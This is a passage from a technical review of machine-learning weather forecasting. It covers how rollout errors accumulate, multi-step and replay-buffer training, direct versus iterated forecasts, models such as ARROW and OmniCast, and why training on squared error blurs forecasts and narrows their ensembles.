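Cai and Lin treat the parallel rise in errors and FID as support for the feedback loop, but the two sets of figures appear to come from different models. The errors at 168 hours are identical to those they report elsewhere for their improved model, while the FID matches that of the original model, whose error in 2-metre temperature at 168 hours was 3.03 degrees.

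The FID is still informative, and it is a better sign of model faults than the error, because chaos would make errors grow even in a perfect model. A perfect model's day-7 forecasts, collected over many dates, would have the same statistics as real weather, so their FID would stay near zero. The rise to 1.105 therefore indicates a fault in the model. Part of the rise may come from the small size of the region, though, since weather from outside replaces much of the weather there within a week and the paper describes no input from beyond the region's edges.

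### What the classifier result proves

The classifier shows that real and predicted states differ consistently after a single step. Slight smoothing would be enough to cause this. A network trained on absolute error tends to leave out a little unpredictable detail, and a classifier that learned to detect the omission could be right every time, however little was missing. Its accuracy measures how reliably the difference appears, not how large it is or whether it harms the next forecast. The FID at 6 hours, after several more steps, was still less than a hundredth of its value at 168 hours.

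Some detectable differences may be harmless. Vonich and Hakim note that learned models strongly damp small-scale noise in their input, so an artefact that a classifier detects could disappear one step later.

A direct test of the feedback loop would compare a model's next forecasts from two inputs with errors of equal size, one from its own output and one resembling ordinary analysis error. Gupta and colleagues did something similar by starting three existing models, FourCastNet 3, Aurora and FengWu, from analyses made by the team's neural network. For geopotential at 500 hPa, these analyses differed from ERA5 by about twice as much as ECMWF's operational analysis does. The forecasts were worse from the start, by the equivalent of less than a day of lead time, but their errors grew at almost the same rate as in forecasts started from ERA5.

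This is evidence against a strong feedback loop, at least in those models. However, Aurora and FengWu had already been trained on their own output, which may have made them less sensitive to it. Unfamiliar input can still reduce accuracy, as it did when AIFS started from ECMWF's altered analyses. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the variable.

### Multi-step training

The oldest common remedy is to train the model on short rollouts, so that it learns to forecast from its own output. GraphCast was first trained on single steps for 300,000 updates, then on rollouts for another 11,000. The rollouts started at 2 steps and grew by one step every 1,000 updates until they reached 12 steps, or three days. The training loss was the squared error averaged over all the steps in the rollout.

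Each update traces the errors back through the whole rollout, which requires the intermediate results of every step. To fit these into memory, the developers put one example on each of 32 chips and recomputed some results instead of storing them. The rollout phase made up 3.5% of the updates but about a fifth of all the model runs in training. The full training took about four weeks.

GraphCast became more accurate at long lead times and less accurate at short ones as its training rollouts grew longer. Smoothing accounts for only part of the long-range gain. When the developers blurred each version's output by the amount that minimised its error, the versions trained with longer rollouts still had lower errors at long lead times.

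In multi-step training, the model receives its own output and the optimiser traces errors back across steps. List, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*, separated the effects of these two changes in simulations of several simpler physical systems. They trained networks on single steps, on rollouts with full tracing, and on rollouts without tracing across steps. Full tracing gave the best results, but rollouts without it came close, which suggests that a less computationally demanding method can keep much of the benefit.

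Training on longer rollouts eventually stops improving forecasts. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) reports that extending rollouts to 48 hours left errors unchanged or increased them at every lead time. An earlier model by Ryan Keisler improved with rollouts of up to 12 steps, but four steps gave most of the gain. Memory is less of an obstacle than it was. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes a way to split the calculation so that 12-step training fits on smaller machines, although the resulting forecasts still lost fine detail at longer lead times.

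### Replay buffers

A replay buffer exposes a model to long rollouts while training it on one step at a time. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), which introduced Aurora, describes the procedure. The buffer stores atmospheric states in memory. At each training step, the model takes a state from the buffer, forecasts the next one, learns from the error and adds its forecast to the buffer. Some stored states are therefore many steps into a rollout. The program also periodically adds fresh analyses to the buffer.

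The optimiser traces the error through only the latest forecast step, so memory use doesn't grow with the length of the rollout. Aurora's developers also left the original weights unchanged and trained small added matrices, a method called low-rank adaptation. For the version that starts from ECMWF's analyses, they trained for 13,000 steps on 20 GPUs, each with a buffer of 200 states, or 4,000 in all. For the first 5,000 training steps, they kept only forecasts of up to four days in the buffer so that the model learned the early part of a rollout first.

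The buffer's own contribution is harder to determine. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a comparison of several models, credits Aurora's rollout training with preventing an instability that affected another model with the same six-hour step. The two models also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The method also works for models that generate ensembles. *Xaurora* (2026) describes turning a version of Aurora into a generative model using a buffer of just 16 states per GPU, with rollouts of up to 72 hours. Each step of such a model requires several passes through the network, so long training rollouts would take even more compute without a buffer.

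### Fine-tuning on one-step output

Cai and Lin propose a simpler method, self-output fine-tuning (SOFT). They freeze a copy of the trained model and use it to make a one-step forecast from a real state. A second copy takes that forecast as input and learns to predict the real state one step later. Training backpropagates errors through the second copy only. The method is in effect a replay buffer that holds only one-step forecasts.

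The table gives the mean absolute errors at 168 hours for SOFT and other methods after the same single-step training. Temperature is in degrees and geopotential is in m²/s².

| Additional training | East Asia, 2-metre temperature | East Asia, 500 hPa geopotential | Europe, 2-metre temperature | Europe, 500 hPa geopotential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 504 | 5.25 | 1,514 |
| Two-step rollouts | 2.90 | 475 | 4.83 | 1,377 |
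| Replay buffer | 2.73 | 447 | 4.57 | 1,289 |
| Random noise in the input | 2.69 | 459 | 5.07 | 1,385 |
| SOFT | 2.61 | 443 | 4.76 | 1,307 |

SOFT reduced the temperature error by 14% in East Asia and 9% in Europe, where the replay buffer did better with 13%. Each method took roughly four to six hours on eight GPUs, so SOFT's advantage over rollouts in this test was more in memory use than in speed. The rollouts had only two steps, compared with GraphCast's 12, so the results don't show that SOFT would beat training with longer rollouts.

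Training with random noise reduced temperature error by 11% in East Asia, which is surprisingly good because the noise looks nothing like the model's own errors. Much of that gain may come from general robustness to imperfect input. In Europe, noise reduced temperature error by only 3%, and training on the model's own output clearly worked better.

In the European results, the replay buffer reduced the FID at 168 hours by 58%, from 2.74 to 1.16, but reduced the temperature error by only 13%. Most of the day-7 error evidently has causes other than mismatch, including chaotic growth.

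SOFT can't fix a poor model either. Cai and Lin also tried it on a version of Pangu-Weather they had trained from scratch on the East Asian region. The error in 2-metre temperature at 168 hours fell from 29.4 to 27.9 degrees, which is still too large for the forecast to be useful.

GenCast produces stable rollouts without any of these remedies. Parthipan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. GenCast learns how values at different places vary together, so its output may look more like the real states it trained on. Diffusion models may also tend to avoid unlikely states, which would keep the rollout close to states like those in the training data but could make extreme weather too rare in the ensemble.

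## Direct forecasts, longer steps and whole-sequence generation

A direct forecast does not use the model's own predictions as input, so errors do not accumulate through repeated steps. Errors in the starting analysis still grow, however, and skipping the intermediate states has drawbacks.

### What a direct forecast costs

Most weather systems move a short distance and change only a little in six hours, but the weather at one place ten days ahead depends on conditions across much of the globe, including storms that have yet to form. A model trained to forecast ten days ahead also has fewer independent examples to learn from, because forty years of reanalysis contain about 58,000 separate six-hour intervals but only about 1,460 separate ten-day ones. Starting ten-day examples at any hour provides more of them, but two examples that share nine days of weather have much in common.

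Direct forecasts at several lead times require either several networks or one network that takes the lead time as an input. *ClimaX* (2023) describes a model pretrained on a large body of climate data, with a separate copy fine-tuned for each lead time. To save that effort, the paper also tests a single copy fine-tuned on six-hour forecasts and rolled out. It reports that the rollout worked reasonably well for a day and then deteriorated quickly. This copy had no multi-step training, so it was a weak baseline for the direct version.

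Direct forecasts for successive days may also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a storm could pass either north or south of Ireland. A direct model that samples each day separately might put it to the north on Tuesday and to the south on Wednesday. Each map is plausible on its own, but no storm would move that way. A rollout avoids this problem because it computes Wednesday's map from Tuesday's. Consistency between days matters to users who need the length of a heatwave or, as in the river example, a total over several days.

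### Bias against variance

Statisticians have compared direct forecasts with rollouts, which they call iterated forecasts, for decades, mostly on economic data. They usually describe the choice as a trade-off between bias, the error that would remain on average over many training samples, and variance, the error that comes from having one particular sample. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, explain that an iterated model uses the data more efficiently but is prone to bias if its one-step rule has the wrong form. A direct model is fitted to the target lead time itself, so a wrong form does less harm, but its parameter estimates are less certain.

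Theorists tended to favour direct forecasts because economists' models are rarely exactly right. Marcellino and his co-authors then compared direct and iterated forecasts on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, at lead times of 3 to 24 months. The iterated forecasts usually had lower errors, by a modest margin that grew with lead time. Direct forecasts did better for wages, prices and money, but only against iterated models that used few past months. *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* similarly finds, from theory and simulations, that iterated forecasts do better with small samples and long lead times, while direct ones may do better if the model misrepresents the dynamics.

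Nonlinear systems add another source of bias. Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, consider a series in which the value after y is f(y) + ε, where ε is random with mean zero and variance σ². Two steps ahead, the mean of the possible values is approximately

f(f(y)) + ½ σ² f″(f(y))

Applying even a perfect one-step model f twice gives f(f(y)), which can differ from the true mean two steps ahead. For example, if f(y) = y² and each step adds noise with variance σ², the true mean is y⁴ + σ², but the iterated forecast is y⁴. A direct model can learn the missing σ² from enough data. In simulations, Ben Taieb and Atiya found that direct models generally had the smallest bias and outperformed the others as the series got longer. "Joint" models, which forecast every lead time at once, had the smallest variance. Overall, they recommended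 a joint model that covers only part of the range at a time.

This bias in the mean arises because the iterated forecast leaves out ε. A rollout that draws a new ε at each step reproduces the whole distribution two steps ahead, including its mean. The argument therefore applies to deterministic rollouts such as GraphCast's, but not to GenCast's, which samples at every step.

With neural networks, the textbook trade-off between bias and variance can also reverse. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, point out that repeating a nonlinear rule makes it more complicated. If a one-step rule contains the product of the last two values, applying it twice creates squared and cubic terms that a direct rule of the same form can't represent. The iterated model can then have lower bias, but small errors in its parameters grow with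 each repetition and raise its variance. They found this pattern in very small networks forecasting two steps ahead on a standard test series. Iteration tended to do better when the noise came from the system itself, and direct forecasts did better when it came from measurement.

### Why average error flatters direct forecasts

A direct network trained to minimise its error at a long lead time learns to blend the possible outcomes, as in Cai and Lin's comparison. It can therefore score better than a realistic rollout that contains the same information about the weather.

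The size of this effect follows from the earlier relation between RMSE and anomaly correlation. Take a realistic forecast whose anomalies have typical size A and correlate with the real ones at r, and multiply every anomaly by r. The pattern is the same as before, but the RMSE falls from

A √(2(1 − r)) to A √(1 − r²)

Shrinking the forecast toward climatology lowers the error by 11% at r = 0.6, the conventional limit of useful skill, and by 19% at r = 0.3. A direct model could therefore beat a rollout by 10% in the second week without having learned anything more about the weather. Uniform shrinking doesn't change anomaly correlation, but removing only the least predictable details improves it, so that score can also rise without the model having learned more.

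Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, attributes part of Pangu-Weather's advantage in average error to such smoothing. Pangu-Weather's maps lost much of their fine detail in the first 24 hours and comparatively little afterwards. This would be expected from a rollout of 24-hour steps, since each step averages over one day's uncertainty rather than the whole forecast's. By day 5, its maps had more variance at the scale of large weather systems than the IFS ensemble mean did, so the model wasn't simply imitating an ensemble mean.

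Scoring the forecast probabilities removes most of this distortion. *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares direct and iterated networks that each turn one probability distribution into a later one. It uses the logarithmic score, which depends on how much probability the forecast assigned to what happened. The direct networks beat the iterated one only at very short lead times. This iterated network had an advantage over the one in the ClimaX test because it was trained on rollouts of up to 128 steps.

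### Fixed and adaptive step lengths

Pangu-Weather still uses a rollout, but with fewer steps. At each point it applies whichever of its four networks has the longest step that fits in the remaining forecast time, so a seven-day forecast takes 7 applications, compared with 28 for a six-hour model. Training is simple because each network learns only its own step, without backpropagation through a rollout. However, each network took about 15 days to train on a cluster of 192 GPUs.

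Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Pangu-Weather*, report a five-day error in 500 hPa geopotential of 297 m²/s², compared with 334 for the IFS and 463 for FourCastNet, an earlier NVIDIA model that they describe as a rollout of six-hour steps. The gap between the two learned models can't be attributed to Pangu-Weather's longer step alone, because Pangu-Weather also treats height as a third dimension, which Bi and colleagues count as their other main improvement.

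Under this scheme, a 23-hour forecast takes six applications of three networks (6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1), while a 24-hour forecast takes a single application of the remaining network. The two forecasts share no intermediate state and have been smoothed by different amounts. Bonavita warns that switching between networks can produce unphysical jumps in time. When researchers chained direct networks by Pangu-Weather's rule in the distribution-to-distribution experiments, the score fluctuated widely and spiked repeatedly from one lead time to another. Each network had trained on bell-shaped input distributions but often received distributions of other shapes from the other networks. Ordinary rollouts have a similar mismatch between training inputs and forecast inputs.

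A fixed rule for choosing time steps also does not adapt to the weather. In *ARROW*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue for long steps when the atmosphere changes gradually and short ones when it changes abruptly. ARROW uses one network for steps of 6, 12 and 24 hours, with some parts shared and others specialised for particular step lengths. A second network, the scheduler, chooses the length of each step based on the current forecast state, the date and the time remaining.

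The scheduler is trained with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each available choice. The reward for each step is the negative of the forecast's RMSE after that step, minus a penalty for taking the step. The developers alternate between training the scheduler and fine-tuning the forecasting network on the schedules it picks, because changing either one changes what is best for the other.

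Tian and colleagues compared four schedules for a 138-hour temperature forecast: the learned one, a random one, 23 steps of 6 hours, and a longest-first rule like Pangu-Weather's (five steps of 24 hours, then one of 12 and one of 6). The learned schedule was the most accurate. The longest-first rule did worse than the 23 short steps, so applying the network fewer times doesn't guarantee a smaller error. If all four schedules used the fine-tuned network, however, the learned one had an advantage, because the network had been trained on it.

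Like other comparisons by average error, the reward can favor smoother forecasts. A network trained on squared error smooths more over a longer step, which lowers RMSE, so the scheduler may partly be learning when to smooth the forecast. ARROW's errors were about 9% below those of the next-best learned model, but the version of Pangu-Weather in that comparison had a five-day geopotential error of 510 m²/s², far above the 297 that its developers reported for the original. ARROW's own error was 371, also higher than the original's. By day 14, ARROW was worse than climatology on all six variables tested.

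### Continuous Ensemble Forecasting

In *Continuous Ensemble Weather Forecasting with Diffusion Models*, Andrae, Landelius and colleagues (2024) try to make direct forecasts for different times consistent with one another. Their diffusion model takes the lead time t and two recent states of the atmosphere as inputs, and turns random noise Z into a sample of the weather at time t. It trains on many lead times, but each example covers only one, so it learns the distribution of the weather at each lead time and nothing explicit about how the weather at one time leads to the weather at the next.

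The method relies on a sampler that adds no further randomness once it has its starting noise. The forecast is then a fixed function of the noise and the lead time:

X(t) = F(Z, t)

Keeping Z the same while increasing the lead time t from 6 hours to 12, 18 and so on produces a sequence of maps. Andrae and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that this sequence is continuous as long as the network's output varies smoothly with t. Each ensemble member gets its own Z, which in effect selects one possible evolution of the weather. No map depends on another, so a computer with enough chips can produce all members and lead times at once.

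A continuous sequence can still be an incorrect weather history. For a single temperature, this kind of sampler preserves rank, so noise at the 90th percentile becomes a temperature at the 90th percentile of the forecast distribution. With fixed noise, a member that starts at the 90th percentile stays there for the whole forecast, whereas real temperatures move up and down within their range. Forecasts with millions of numbers have no simple ranking, but the problem remains because a member's state at any one time determines its noise, and therefore all its other states.

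The remedy is to let the noise drift. From one lead time to the next, Δ later, it changes according to

Z_new = e^(−ρΔ) Z_old + √(1 − e^(−2ρΔ)) ν

where ν is fresh random noise. With ρ = 0 the noise is fixed, and with very large ρ it is independent at each time. The two coefficients keep the variance of Z at 1 for any ρ. The distribution of forecasts at each lead time is therefore the same whatever the value of ρ, and so are the expected CRPS and spread-skill ratio. None of those scores can tell a consistent sequence from a jumble.

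To check consistency, the team measured the average hour-to-hour change in 850 hPa temperature in forecasts of up to a day. With independent noise, the changes were much too large. With fixed noise, they were close to those in ERA5 but shrank as lead time increased. Drifting noise stopped the shrinkage. The test is limited because the average change can be the right size even when the pattern of change is physically unrealistic.

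The direct method does well at short lead times but poorly at long ones. The table gives RMSE and CRPS for 500 hPa geopotential, in m²/s². All results come from 50-member ensembles produced by diffusion models with the same small network design.

| Method | Day 5 RMSE | Day 5 CRPS | Day 5 spread-skill ratio | Day 10 RMSE | Day 10 CRPS | Day 10 spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, any lead time to day 10 | 708 | 321 | 0.59 | 886 | 407 | 0.60 |
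| Rollout, 6-hour steps | 602 | 288 | 0.75 | 812 | 392 | 0.88 |
| Hybrid, 24-hour steps filled in directly | 561 | 257 | 0.86 | 766 | 355 | 0.93 |
| Rollout, 24-hour steps | 544 | 243 | 0.84 | 751 | 335 | 0.94 |

The RMSE here is computed from the ensemble mean for every method, so smoothing gives the direct forecasts no special advantage. In this fairer comparison, they had higher RMSE than both rollouts.

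Andrae and colleagues suggest that the link between the starting state and the weather many days later is too weak for the network to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that learned no link should fall back on climatology, with a spread-skill ratio near 1. Instead, the direct ensemble was much too narrow, and its day-10 error was higher than the 807 m²/s² that Tian and colleagues report for climatology on a finer grid in the same test year. The model had learned relationships that didn't hold. This looks like the high variance that classical theory predicts for direct models with too few independent examples, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

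The hybrid uses direct forecasting only for lead times up to 24 hours, where it works. The model samples the state a day ahead, samples the states at hours 6, 12 and 18 directly, and then repeats the process from the 24-hour state. A ten-day forecast therefore chains 10 steps instead of 40, and takes 8 seconds per member instead of 32. At day 5, the hybrid's RMSE was 7% lower than the six-hour rollout's, and its CRPS was 11% lower. When the team trained the hybrid five times from different initial weights, the day-5 RMSE had a standard deviation of 16. The RMSE gap between the hybrid and the 24-hour rollout is about the size of this chance variation, while the gap to the six-hour rollout is clearly larger.

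The hybrid's advantage is larger for hourly maps. An ordinary rollout with one-hour steps was much less accurate than one with 6-hour or 24-hour steps, while the hybrid produced hourly forecasts without losing accuracy. Interpolating between the maps of a coarser rollout gave much worse results. A version of the hybrid trained only on even-numbered hours did nearly as well at the odd ones. That version's main weakness was 2-metre temperature in the first hour after each restart, where it had to extrapolate below the shortest lead time in its training.

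The joins between days remain a weak point, since each 24-hour block starts with new noise. As future work, the team proposes linking the noise across blocks. All these tests used five variables on a 5.625-degree grid, which has only 2,048 points. It is still unknown whether the results hold at GenCast's 0.25-degree resolution.

### OmniCast

Another way to make forecasts for different times consistent with each other is to generate them jointly, so that the model learns their relationships from the data. *OmniCast* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) generates 44 daily states this way.

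This many global maps would be too much data for a transformer, so a separate network first compresses them. It turns each state, 69 variables on a grid of 128 × 256 points, into 8 × 16 = 128 tokens of 1,024 numbers each, a 17-fold reduction. The starting state and the 44 future ones together make 45 × 128 = 5,760 tokens. Compressing and restoring a state, even without forecasting, introduces a typical error of 27 m²/s² in 500 hPa geopotential and 0.7 degrees in 2-metre temperature. These errors matter most in the first days, when good forecasts have small errors.

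During training, the program hides at least half of the future tokens at random, and sometimes all of them. The transformer receives the starting state and any visible future tokens, and computes a vector for each hidden position. A small diffusion network then turns that vector into a probability distribution for the missing token. An additional squared-error loss penalizes errors over the first ten days. Its weight falls by a factor of e each day, so day 1 receives nearly two thirds of the total weight.

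To make a forecast, OmniCast starts with all 44 days hidden and fills them in over 44 rounds. In each round, it samples a random selection of tokens from anywhere in space and time, conditioned on the tokens already sampled, so it may fill in part of day 30 before part of day 3. Repeating the process with new random numbers gives another ensemble member.

This removes the day-by-day chain, but the model still depends on its own output. The visible tokens come from real weather during training, but the model generates them itself when forecasting, so an early mistake can still cause errors in later rounds. The model also draws the tokens within each round independently, so it cannot coordinate them.

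The effect of the filling order suggests that these approximations matter. If the model had learned every conditional distribution exactly and filled in one token at a time, any order would give the same distribution of forecasts. In practice, filling in whole days, in sequence or in random order, made the ensemble underdispersive, and only the fully random order gave adequate spread. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the better spread to the extra randomness of the order. They also raised the sampling "temperature", which scales the noise in the diffusion network, to 1.3. Values below 1 gave too little spread, and 1.5 made the RMSE and CRPS worse. OmniCast's calibration at these ranges therefore comes partly from adjusting the sampler.

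In 50-member forecasts for 2022, OmniCast was somewhat less accurate than its competitors in the first days. From about day 10, its RMSE matched that of ECMWF's ensemble and was lower than those of the British, US and Chinese ensembles. Beyond day 15, its CRPS was better than ECMWF's. It had almost no average bias, and its power spectra were much closer to those of real weather than Pangu-Weather's or GraphCast's. Its RMSE was also lower than theirs, but that comparison is less informative because OmniCast was scored on an ensemble mean and the other two on single forecasts. At lead times where day-to-day weather is largely unpredictable, low bias and a suitable spread can also explain much of a good CRPS.

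The directly fine-tuned ClimaX had errors similar to OmniCast's at these long ranges. This comparison again uses average error, on which smooth forecasts do well. ClimaX can't produce a set of possible six-week weather sequences, and it needs a separate network for every lead time.

Training on long sequences makes forecasts less accurate at short lead times. Versions of OmniCast trained on shorter sequences or smaller intervals, and then rolled out, were better in the first days and worse after several weeks. Ben Taieb and Atiya make a similar compromise in preferring joint models that cover only part of the forecast range.

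For forecasts of up to 15 days at 0.25 degrees, Nguyen and colleagues returned to rollouts. They trained a version that generates only the states 12 and 24 hours ahead, and fed the latest state back in until it reached the target time. In tests on 2020 data, it was about as good as IFS ENS and slightly behind GenCast in RMSE, CRPS and spread-skill ratio. Whole-sequence generation thus remains untested at GenCast's range and resolution. A likely obstacle is the length of the sequence. Each compressed state has 4,050 tokens at 0.25 degrees, so 30 future states and the starting one would make about 125,000. A transformer would have to compare more than 400 times as many pairs of tokens as in the six-week version.

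OmniCast's clearest advantage in the 15-day test was speed. It produced a forecast in 29 seconds, while GenCast took 480 seconds on a different type of chip. The speed comes from working on compressed states and running the large network once per state, whereas GenCast runs its full network 50 times per state. A conventional rollout can also do both, so it can have the same benefit.

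## Why models trained on squared error blur, and what that does to their ensembles

The averaging that smooths direct forecasts also blurs rollouts, and the amount of blur depends largely on how far ahead the model was trained to forecast.

### The best squared-error forecast is an average

Let X be the starting state, Y the later value of some quantity, and f the forecast, which can depend only on X. Write m for the conditional mean E[Y | X], the average of Y over all occasions that start from X. Then

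E[(Y − f)² | X] = E[(Y − m + m − f)² | X]

= E[(Y − m)² | X] + (m − f)²

The cross term disappears because Y − m averages to zero. The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the error is lowest when f equals m. More data or a larger network won't remove the blur, because better training only brings the forecast closer to this average.

The law of total variance gives the amount of variability that the forecast loses:

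Var(Y) = Var(m) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The natural variance of the weather equals the variance of the best squared-error forecast plus that forecast's mean squared error. Natural variance doesn't depend on lead time, so as the error grows, the variance of the forecast has to shrink by the same amount. If the best forecast correlates with the truth at r, it keeps a fraction r² of the natural variance: 81% at r = 0.9, 36% at 0.6 and 9% at 0.3. At day 10, the mean of ECMWF's ensemble has a correlation of about 0.6, and a perfectly trained squared-error forecast with the same skill would have anomalies about 60% as large as real ones.

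A forecast drawn at random from the distribution of possible outcomes has √2 times the RMSE of that distribution's mean, because the forecast's own variance adds to that of the truth. This holds at every lead time, even while the forecast still has skill. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, trace the factor to 1974 work by the meteorologist Cecil Leith.

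### A storm in the wrong place

Meteorologists call this effect the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the storm occurred and once where it was forecast. Suppose a small storm adds 20 metres per second to the wind and is equally likely to hit any one of four towns. The table gives the squared errors, summed over the four towns and averaged over the four outcomes.

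| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Full-strength storm at one town | 600 |
| No storm | 400 |
| An extra 5 m/s at all four towns | 300 |

Forecasting a full-strength storm at the wrong town gives a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800, twice that of forecasting no storm. The forecast with the lowest squared error on average is a weak wind over all four towns, even though that cannot happen.

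Training on absolute error, as Pangu-Weather's developers did, doesn't avoid the problem. Expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast for each town is the median. Each town has a three in four chance of no storm, so the forecast with the lowest expected error has no storm anywhere.

### Power spectra and effective resolution

Small features become unpredictable sooner than large ones, so they fade first. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show this by splitting each map into spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Wavenumber k corresponds to a wavelength of about 40,000/k kilometres. If P_f and P_o are the power of the forecast and of the analysis at one wavenumber, and C is their coherence (the correlation between the two at that scale), that wavenumber contributes

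P_f + P_o − 2C √(P_f P_o)

to the squared error. The contribution is smallest when √(P_f / P_o) = C, so at every scale the best amplitude, as a fraction of the real one, equals the correlation.

The team checked this on a one-degree version of GraphCast, using temperature features about 400 kilometres across. Early in training, the network smoothed these features away. As it learned to predict them, it restored some of their amplitude, and the curves for amplitude and predictive skill stayed close together throughout training.

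*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* compares ten models and reports that every one trained on squared error loses small-scale energy. The loss can be large after only a day. In *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026), one-day forecasts of 10-metre wind from two deterministic models, Stormer and ArchesWeather, had 24% and 47% of the real energy at the finest scale of a 1.5-degree grid, while those from two probabilistic models had 96% and 97%. Temperature at 2 metres hardly blurs, probably because it follows the terrain, which the model receives as a fixed input.

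Effective resolution summarises the loss in one number, the shortest wavelength at which forecasts still have a realistic amount of variability. Subich and colleagues set the cutoff where a quarter of the energy is missing. By this measure, GraphCast's five-day forecasts have an effective resolution of 1,250 kilometres, although its grid points are only 28 kilometres apart.

*On the effective resolution of AI weather models* (Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2025) proposes rescaling the spectra before comparing two models' squared errors, so that neither scores better just for being smoother.

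### Why longer training rollouts blur more

A model trained on single six-hour steps averages only over the uncertainty within one step, however long the rollout, as does Pangu-Weather with its 24-hour steps. Multi-step training adds the errors at later steps to the loss, and the output that minimises the squared error at day 3 is the mean of the possible day-3 states. The model has to use the same weights for every step, which may partly explain why GraphCast lost accuracy at short lead times as its training rollouts grew.

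Selz and colleagues state as a general result that an ideal, perfectly trained model follows the mean of the forecast distribution over the range of lead times in its loss. A later version of the work, *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (2026), adds the word "approximately".

ECMWF trained its first AIFS on squared error up to 72 hours ahead, and the model produced blurred forecasts. *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS* (Alexe, Lang and colleagues, 2024) describes the smoothing as excessive and harmful to ensembles, whose members need to vary as much as the real atmosphere does.

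### What perturbed inputs leave out

The obvious way to get an ensemble from a deterministic model is to run it from many slightly different starting states. Let s stand for one of these states. The full uncertainty in Y then has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | s]) + E[Var(Y | s)]

An ideal squared-error model returns E[Y | s] for each s, so the spread of its ensemble contains only the first part, while the error of the ensemble mean contains both. If the parts are equal, the spread-skill ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The second part comes to dominate as lead time increases. At long enough lead times, the conditional mean is climatology for every starting state, so all the members would coincide when the error is largest. The members of real rollouts don't converge completely, because their training losses cover a few days at most.

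Larger perturbations can add spread, but those big enough for day 7 are usually too big for day 1, and they make each member less accurate.

Differences between trained models can also add spread. Subich and colleagues cite a large ensemble built from 29 separately trained copies of one network, each run from perturbed starting states. It was well calibrated even though every member was as smooth as a typical deterministic forecast, so good spread is still possible with blurred forecasts, though harder to get.

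### The lagged-ensemble benchmark

Comparing the spread of different models is hard because each team perturbs its inputs differently. Brenowitz and colleagues avoided this problem by using the lagged ensemble, a method from the 1980s. They took nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart and were all valid at the same time, and treated them as ensemble members. A "five-day" lagged ensemble combines forecasts made three to seven days ahead. It can't be issued in real time, because four of the nine forecasts start after the nominal start date, but it needs no tuning and works for any archive of past forecasts.

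The members aren't interchangeable, so a spread-skill ratio of 1 is no longer the right target. The team instead used a lagged ensemble of IFS forecasts as the benchmark. The day-to-day variations in its CRPS at day 5 tracked those of ECMWF's operational ensemble well.

The test used forecasts from January to October 2018, scored against ERA5. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both had lower RMSE than the IFS as single forecasts, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. The three were almost tied when scored as lagged ensembles, and Pangu-Weather had the best CRPS for 500 hPa height at many lead times. GraphCast's ensemble had the least spread relative to the error of its mean.

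GraphCast and Pangu-Weather differ in many ways, so the team varied the training of a single model, NVIDIA's SFNO. They trained it first on single six-hour steps, then on rollouts of up to 11 steps. As the rollouts got longer, the RMSE of single forecasts of 850 hPa temperature fell substantially, while the CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean improved much less. The spread also dropped at every stage, so most of the apparent gain in accuracy came from reduced variance.

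Blurring accounted for only part of GraphCast's long-range gain from multi-step training, so Brenowitz and colleagues go too far when they argue that better deterministic scores at long lead times always come from reduced variance.

Architecture also affects ensemble spread. SFNO's first layer coarsens the input map, and reducing the coarsening raised spread relative to error for several variables. Skill did not improve significantly, and removing the coarsening altogether raised the training time from 8 hours to 89 on 64 GPUs.

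### Perturbing Pangu-Weather

Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, compared three ways of perturbing one model's starting state. They ran 50-member ensembles of Pangu-Weather every day of 2022, out to nearly eight days, and scored them over Europe against ERA5. The perturbations were:

- random noise, independent at every grid point, with a standard deviation of 0.1% of the variable's own
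- scaled differences between two past ERA5 states from the same month in different years
- the perturbed starting states of IFS ENS

They also tried two statistical methods, EasyUQ and a small neural network called DRN. Both learn from four years of past forecasts how large Pangu-Weather's errors tend to be, then turn a single forecast into a distribution at each grid point. The table gives the CRPS, with temperature in degrees and geopotential in m²/s².

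| Method | 2-metre temperature, 6–48 hours | 2-metre temperature, 120 hours and beyond | 500 hPa geopotential, 120 hours and beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ENS | 0.57 | 1.05 | 291 |
| Random noise | 0.60 | 1.51 | 429 |
| Past-state differences | 0.50 | 1.07 | 300 |
| IFS starting states | 0.83 | 1.57 | 473 |
| EasyUQ | 0.43 | 1.13 | 336 |
| DRN | 0.41 | 1.10 | 325 |

All three perturbed ensembles were clearly underdispersive for 10-metre wind and 2-metre temperature. The ensemble perturbed with past-state differences did best and came close to IFS ENS at long range. It was also better calibrated than the other two for 500 hPa geopotential.

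The other two ensembles scored poorly for additional reasons. One used noise of 0.1%, which is far smaller than real analysis error, though the team chose it because it worked better than the larger noise used with an earlier model. The other started from IFS states, which differ systematically from ERA5, so its forecasts were strongly biased from the start.

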